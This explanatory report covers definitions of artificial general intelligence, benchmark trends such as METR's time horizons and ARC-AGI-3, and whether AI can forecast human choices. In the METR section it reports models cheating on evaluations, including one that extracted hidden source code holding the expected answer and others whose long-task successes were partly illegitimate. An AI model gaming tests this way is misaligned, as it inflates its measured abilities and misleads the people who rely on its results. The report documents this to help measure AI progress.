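# Artificial general intelligence, the pace of AI progress, and forecasts of when AI will predict human choices

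## What artificial general intelligence means, and what predicting people would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks count and how well a system must do them, so whether someone thinks AGI already exists now depends largely on their definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing.

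Predicting what people will choose is a different ability from general intelligence. A baker who orders flour based on last year's receipts predicts customers' choices tolerably well without AI. A system might also prove theorems that no mathematician can prove, yet be bad at predicting what someone will choose for lunch. Whether progress in general ability brings progress in predicting people is an empirical question, and nobody can answer it without first defining both abilities.

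### Language models, fine-tuning and benchmarks

Nearly all the systems in the current AGI debate are large language models. A developer trains such a model by having it repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the errors. The trained model can answer questions, write code or operate a computer. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that, according to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, such a simple task produces so many abilities because predicting the next word well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Some of that knowledge is about people, who wrote the text and mostly wrote about each other. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

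Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. A psychologist can also use it to make a language model predict people's choices, such as which gamble they will take, by training it on records of what people picked.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. The scores mean little if the answers were in the model's training data. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write that AI companies sometimes train on data very similar to the test, and suggest rewording the questions to detect this. Burnell and colleagues would rather keep the tests private. Tests of how well a model predicts people need the same precaution. In those tests, "held-out data" means people, questions or experiments that nobody used in training.

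### How people define AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) discusses objections to this definition. Emotional intelligence and artistic creativity have no clear price, and a system that could do a job may not count as outperforming anyone if law or custom keeps it out of that job. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a cruder commercial definition, AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that a fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now treats AGI as something closer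 to a mission or a spirit.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with two scales. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that they define performance as the depth of a system's abilities, or how it compares with people on a given task, and generality as the breadth of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds as percentiles of skilled adults. "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. "Emerging" AGI ranks below all of these. The Go-playing program AlphaGo rates as Virtuoso, but narrow. Comparing systems with skilled adults makes the thresholds much harder to reach, because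 a system's accounting is measured against that of accountants rather than the general public.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. If two programs play a game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the faster learner counts as more intelligent. Chollet does not treat skill itself as intelligence because, with enough practice data, a developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any single task and still have it fail at the next one.

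Hendrycks and colleagues take the most literal approach and give machines the kinds of test that psychologists give people. By their definition, an AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They base their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human intelligence that psychologists developed over decades by working out which test scores rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started with 16 broad human abilities, left out six physical or sensory ones, and built ten machine domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, which they divide among smaller tests. Arithmetic, for instance, is worth 2 points, and a model earns both by scoring above 95% on a set of word problems, provided that it has not memorised them.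 The total is the "AGI score", and a model that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
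| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other mental tests. Nobody knows whether that holds for machines, so Hendrycks and colleagues give all ten domains equal weight. They also chose to add the scores up; a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, would give GPT-5 zero. They warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related complaint that although the underlying theory is fixed, the scorer still chooses the weights, the rule for combining scores and how to adapt human tests to machines.

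This score measures understanding of other minds mainly through "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, which counts for 2 of the 100 points and falls under on-the-spot reasoning. In a sample question, Mary picks up a can of crisps that, unknown to her, contains mould, and the model must work out whether she is likely to be aware of it. To earn the points, a model has to reach human-level accuracy on two published benchmarks of such questions (87.5% on one, 85.4% on the other). Cognitive empathy falls under common sense, and recognising emotions in faces falls under vision. GPT-5 already had both theory-of-mind points in 2025, so later improvements in that ability can't raise the total. The right answer to the question about Mary also follows from the story, so a model can answer it without forecasting what a real shopper will do.

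Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, give understanding people a larger role. They include social cognition among their ten faculties and describe theory of mind as important for predicting and explaining what others do. They propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting a percentile for each faculty, without an overall score. So far this is only a plan for measurement. As of March 2026, they counted social cognition among the areas with large gaps in the available tests.

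### Verdicts on the systems of late 2026

The strongest public models in late 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. They do best by Chollet's standard, or at least on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that grew out of it. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the system has to explore, build a model of how the environment works, find the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported in May 2026 that two leading models of the time scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By 17 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

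That passes the test but less clearly meets the definition, under which experience counts against a system, because a frontier model has been trained on a large part of the internet before it is given its first puzzle. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that ARC Prize cautions against reading a saturated ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

AGI has not yet arrived by the economic definition, as far as the public evidence shows. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for the first GPT-6 Astra, released in September: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't compare the model with people who do those jobs, so they can't settle the question alone, but they are hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at *most* work. Bauschard (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* and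 chooses the term "proto-AGI". Huxiu reports that a small San Francisco shop under AI management fell behind on the rent, approved leave blindly and lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop proves little, but it illustrates the kind of judgement that "most economically valuable work" includes.

A system's rating on the Morris scale depends on which tasks are tested, and the definition does not specify them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates the systems of about 2024 as Emerging AGI. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that a 2025 update of the framework kept that rating. He argued early in 2026 that the models were still worse than almost all humans at running a project for more than a few days, navigating websites and dealing with people who were trying to cheat them. Parts of that assessment are already out of date, since by September Huxiu was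 describing GPT-6 as working alone for days on tasks that span several trades. Competent now looks too low a rating for mathematics and code. Whether models are Competent at "most tasks" of skilled adults is arguable, and nobody seems to have taken the measurements that would settle it.

Unlike the other measures, the Hendrycks score has no published value for any of these models. In August 2026 the definition's official site still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original paper's scores in November. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so no mathematical result of 2026 could add a point. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 35 are in memory, vision and speed. Storing new memories may well still be the obstacle. Huxiu reports that Astra invents its own notation to handle strange environments and works very efficiently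 with it, but discards it when the task ends.

Depending on the definition, the same models succeed almost perfectly, fail, fall on the borderline, or get no result. The definitions disagree because one measures how fast a system learns in a new setting, another whether employers would be better off with it, a third how it ranks against skilled people, and a fourth whether it lacks any basic human faculty. A model that learns a game in minutes but forgets it by the next session does well on the first measure and badly on the last.

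### Has it arrived?

At the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. According to Huxiu, three OpenAI executives gave three different answers, and one of them put progress at 80%.

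A more careful case that AGI has already arrived predates Astra. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarises a February 2026 article in *Nature* by Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who define general intelligence as breadth together with depth and say it does not require perfection or universality. This is somewhat persuasive, since no single human can do everything that humans can do, and we still call a surgeon who cannot cook intelligent. Agüera y Arcas goes further and separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general because people could ask them for an open-ended range of things. On that view, AGI arrived years ago with those language models and has been improving since.

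Opponents of calling today's systems AGI mostly accept that the systems are broad but deny that breadth is enough. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person and should have read far less, which applies Chollet's efficiency criterion to all of training. Goertzel, after using Astra, said that it only did faster what he could do himself and that it lacked a creative spark. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the philosopher Raphaël Millière names continual learning (taking in new experience without losing the old) as one candidate for what is missing. Todd argues that the human level is worth marking because an AI below it remains a tool, while one that can do nearly everything a person can do would act more like an addition to the workforce. The term AGI was meant to warn of that change, and it can no longer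 do so if it is applied to today's systems. This seems the better argument for a high threshold, though it is about usage and doesn't establish how close the systems are to that threshold.

Some critics doubt the scores themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation. The best-documented example involves the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW argues that this weakens OpenAI's claim, but it could equally be a reason to test models in the form in which people use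 them. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its tools, though they concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on what engineers have built around it. Because the harness affects the score so much, it is invalid to compare Astra's 99.9% in one harness with an older model's 7.8% in the other, as many outlets did.

People with incompatible definitions of AGI can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has arrived, so their disagreement doesn't prove that it hasn't. Huxiu makes the further argument that it does, because a real arrival would end the debate. The underlying factual questions are narrower. They are whether the systems retain what they learn, how much data they need, and how often they fail on long jobs. None of these arguments depends on how well a system predicts people.

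### What there is to predict about people

Most definitions of AGI set the bar at human level, and humans are often wrong about each other. A system could match an educated adult on every test of social understanding and still predict poorly what a particular stranger will do, so reliable prediction needs its own standard. At a minimum, a reliable forecaster must commit to an answer before seeing the outcome, accurately state how often such answers will be wrong, and beat a simple alternative. To show that it is reliable "across many contexts", it must be tested on new people, new questions and new settings, with separate results for each, because an average of 80% can hide a setting where the model does no better than chance.

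These conditions require different things depending on what is being predicted. One target is the distribution of answers in a group, such as the share of Spanish adults who would support a tax or the number of shoppers who would take the cheaper phone. Suppose that real answers split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three options and a model forecasts 60, 25 and 15. Half the sum of the absolute gaps, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, is 10 points. Two random samples of a thousand people each would typically differ by only two or three points on such a question, so a reliable model's error would have to be about that small. The model would also have to predict the answers of subgroups and the spread of opinion about as accurately. Simulated people tend to resemble one another more than real people do. A model with this fault, known as variance collapse, can get an average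 right while missing nearly everyone whose views differ from it. A test across contexts would use questions that pollsters wrote after the model's training ended, in several countries and languages.

A second target is the treatment effect, which is the difference that a change such as a new letter, price or message makes to a group's average response. A model can do well on this target and badly on the first, or the reverse. Suppose a reminder letter raises on-time tax payment from 40% to 46%. A model that forecasts 60% without the letter and 66% with it gets the effect exactly right, even though both forecasts are 20 points too high. A model that forecasts 43% in both cases is within three points each time but misses the effect, which is what the tax office needs to know. A reliable model would get the direction and size of effects right, including for the many interventions that do nothing,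 where a model trained on textbooks may wrongly predict a famous effect. Testing this requires experiments that cover different fields and populations and whose results were unpublished when the model's training ended.

Another task is predicting a named person's next choice. A forecaster can know that a town will split 60 to 40 without knowing who is on which side. Naming the majority option for everybody is then right 60% of the time, and nothing does better without information about the individuals. A model built from one person's data to answer or choose as that person would is often called a digital twin. People are also inconsistent, which limits any predictor's accuracy, so researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later and the model matches 68%, its normalised accuracy is 85%.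 But if guessing the most popular option every time would match 66%, that guess has a normalised accuracy of 82.5%, and the personal data adds only 2.5 percentage points. A test of many contexts would build the model from one part of someone's life, such as survey answers, and score it on another, such as purchases or votes. It would check what the person did as well as what they said they would do.

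The last target is how a person's life goes over years, including their income, their health, and whether a marriage or a job lasts. Predicting the person's choices is not enough for this, because much of the outcome depends on events they don't choose and that no data about them would reveal, such as a factory closure, an illness or a chance meeting. The forecaster should therefore give probabilities instead of a single confident forecast. The forecasts are reliable if about 20% of the people given a 20% chance of losing their job within five years do lose it, and if the forecasts separate high risks from low ones better than a simple statistical formula with a few background facts. Researchers can test this on archived records, provided that the model sees nothing from after the cut-off date, or they can seal the forecasts and wait. Either way, they would need to repeat the test for other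 generations and countries, since a model that learned from people who started work in a boom may fail for those who started in a slump. They would also need to keep the forecasts from anyone who might act on them, because a bank that refuses a loan over a predicted bankruptcy, for example, can help cause it.

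## Benchmark evidence on how fast AI abilities are rising

Anyone arguing that general AI progress will make AI better at predicting people has to measure that progress first. Ordinary test scores are a poor measure because nobody knows whether ten extra points on a chemistry exam represent more progress than ten on a coding test. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a stated probability. This is probably the most quoted measure of AI progress, but it covers much less than people often assume.

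### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI gets. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one expert finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

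METR then puts the model in a harness that lets it use a computer and runs it six times on every task, which comes to roughly a thousand runs. A program marks the results, and human reviewers check any run that looks like cheating. The outcome is a success rate for each task, which METR sets against the task's length. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

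p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × d))

Here p is the chance of success, d is the number of doublings by which the task is shorter than the model's 50% horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.6. A 3-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so b × d is 1.2 and the chance of success is about 77%. A 24-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the chance drops to 35%.

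The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The model in the example has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and reaches 80% on tasks 2.3 doublings shorter, or about 2 hours 25 minutes. If its curve were flatter, its 80% horizon would be shorter, because it would fail more often on easy tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

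A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR compares the two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

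### Doubling times

In its first paper, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year (2^(12/7)). An exponential curve fitted that history much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

The trend has been steeper since then. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

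| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time (range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| After the March 2026 correction | since 2023 | 129 days (104–158) | 7.1-fold |
| New task suite, November 2026 | recent frontier models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

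The 2024 row covers only a few models, and METR gives no range for it. The March correction fixed a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0 but hardly changed the doubling time. Even the range around the 129-day doubling time is wide, equivalent to between 5-fold and 11-fold growth a year.

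Some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better overall but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### The latest horizons

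In early 2023, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Metavert took these more recent values from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
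| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

The 50% and 80% columns don't always rank the models the same way. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon. Its 50% horizon is 2.4 times as long as Opus 4.5's, while its 80% horizon is only 1.4 times as long. The 80% column is the relevant one for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and its figures are four to ten times shorter.

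METR warns that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. When a model succeeds on most of the tasks, there is hardly any data near the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as the reason for the huge interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

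Cheating made the next major reading unusable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert reports that Sol's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't endorse any of these figures. Other models cheated too. In a review covering February and March, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If nobody removed such runs, a true success rate of 42% would look like 50%.

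METR published a new suite with much longer tasks on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. This agrees fairly well with the older data, since a task length of twelve hours in February, doubling every 129 days, would have reached about 38 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. A week is also close to the top of Cotra's range, with a month of the year left. But it is a rough figure, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

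### Does the trend survive reanalysis?

The human times are the weakest part of the method, and two outside reanalyses help show how much that matters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two experts would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

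This makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that grows with task length, however, would distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's stronger experts did the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and horizons have been growing faster than METR thinks.

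Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. He re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models with a flexible curve that lets the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

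Part of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 may come from models crossing that easy stretch, but this can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. Fithian's curve is close to a straight line over that whole range. Even Opus 4.6's lower bound of 5.3 hours would mean more than two doublings in the year, faster than the original seven-month trend. So the acceleration looks real, at least for the kind of work in METR's suite.

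### Work that nobody can mark automatically

That work is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, in self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The models it tested also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

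One cause of this bias towards checkable work is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in code and mathematics to this method, and notes that it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to appear. For instance, the quality of a new research direction may take years to become clear.

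METR added some tasks that test judgement to its November suite. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. However, there are too few of these tasks to calculate a doubling time for judgement.

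Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The shortfall is larger in figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, which Naam (2026) used in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart to the same models gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

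Those multiples depend on Naam's extrapolation, since METR never measured the models in question. But there is a large gap even without the extrapolation, because the 3.1 hours METR measured for Mythos Preview is 12 to 21 times as long as the companies' figures. Some of the remaining gap may exist because staff can give an AI tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum.

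If the gap were constant, real work would just lag behind the chart by a fixed number of doublings. At 129 days per doubling, a gap of 33 to 41 times is a lag of a little under two years. Naam says that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, benchmark trends overstate both how capable AI is at ordinary work and how fast it is improving. Four months at one company is thin evidence for this, but it is useful because it comes from real work, and very little other evidence does.

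A pilot study suggests that newer models help people work faster than older ones do, at least when the goal is clear. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 while they tried to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the study covered only one task, and its results could be measured simply by timing the script.

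### Pooled indices and worn-out tests

A second way to measure the pace is to combine results from many benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does to place models on a single scale. The statistical method resembles the one behind METR's curve but doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks. Epoch estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

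The index helps with saturation, where models get nearly everything right and a test can no longer distinguish them. On a logistic curve, the improvement that raises a score from 50% to 73% raises a score of 95% only to 98%, and one of 99% to 99.6%, which would look as if progress had stopped. A few questions with wrong answer keys can hide such small gains completely. Very hard tests have the opposite problem, because models can improve a great deal before they score anything. Leading models went from almost nothing to full marks on ARC-AGI-3 within about six months, and neither score is a good measure of their ability. A pooled index can rely on whichever tests are still informative at each level of ability, provided that someone keeps writing harder ones.

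Its drawback is that the points have no natural meaning. A higher score is good evidence that a model is more capable, but a ten-point gain near the top of the scale may reflect a larger or smaller change in ability than a ten-point gain near the bottom. Claims that progress is accelerating are therefore less secure than claims about which model is more capable. Hours of human time are easier to interpret, though Fithian's flat stretch shows that they have a similar problem.

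With that reservation, the pooled evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before the newer "reasoning" models, so it might not show an acceleration even if there was one.

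METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and the lower end would be a fairly modest speed-up. The comparison uses Epoch's index, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

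### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) bases its estimate on models released from 2010 to early 2024. Whitfill and colleagues put the historical growth in compute slightly lower, at a factor of three to four a year, about the same rate as the growth in time horizons. These are still the usual figures, although both cover a period before the models of 2026.

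Horizons no longer grow at the same rate as training compute. They have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, and perhaps tenfold lately, so larger training runs can't fully explain the growth unless each increase in compute now lengthens horizons more than it used to. Reinforcement learning is the most likely source of the extra growth. It used a small share of total compute when developers first applied it at scale, so they could multiply that share several times without making total compute grow any faster. They can't keep doing this for long once reinforcement learning uses a large share. Progress could then slow towards its older pace, unless AI systems contribute enough to research to make up the difference.

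### Results in mathematics and science

Open research problems are a useful check on benchmark results because they have no known answers for a model to memorise. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of true-or-false values. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation had a machine-checked proof, and researchers found simpler proofs within days.

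A single famous result shows what a system can do at its best but not how often it succeeds. A larger release by OpenAI the same month gives some idea of the success rate. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these open problems.

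Mathematics is as easy to check as any work, so these results confirm the benchmark trend only where it was already strongest. Biology is a harder test because a laboratory experiment has to confirm the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that general-purpose models designed new proteins to attach to chosen targets, while specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and UA.News reports that about 11% of the designs worked. This low success rate is acceptable because a laboratory can test many candidates and discard the failures, which someone relying on a forecast of another person's choice usually can't do.

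### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests come closer to testing whether AI can predict people, because many of the events they cover depend on human decisions, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill or a government will sign a ceasefire. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks both people and AI systems for probabilities on future events and scores them when the outcomes are known. No model can have seen the answers in training, because forecasters submit their probabilities before the outcomes exist.

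AI systems have quickly caught up with professional forecasters at predicting events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. The scale is logarithmic, so a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots, for example 61% instead of 50%. A 0.26-point lead corresponds to 50.13% instead of 50%. In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before.

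The questions change every season, so part of the fall from 20 points may be luck. Two close results in a row make it unlikely that luck explains most of it. The contests are good evidence that AI systems can now forecast public events, including ones that people decide, about as well as skilled professionals. An overall score can't show whether AI systems do equally well on different kinds of questions, such as votes in parliament and inflation figures.

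Public decisions are also unusually well documented. Before a parliament votes, its members give interviews, parties count their expected votes and journalists report the totals. A forecaster can combine this information with the results of similar past votes. A shopper choosing between two phones leaves no such record. A model that forecasts the vote well may have learned a lot about institutions but little about the people in them.

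A tie between bots and professional forecasters also doesn't show how accurate either side is. Two forecasters will tie at predicting flips of a fair coin, however much one of them knows about coins. Better models will add little if the bots and the professionals have both already extracted nearly all the information in the public evidence, but if both are still missing a great deal, the bots could soon be far ahead.

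## How predictable people's choices are in theory

Even the best possible forecaster would predict people's choices with less than 100% accuracy, which limits how much forecasts can improve. People answer the same question differently on different days, and the available data leaves out much of what influences their choices. For example, a shopper might buy ice cream because a friend phoned with bad news, and a model with her entire purchase history would still fail to predict it.

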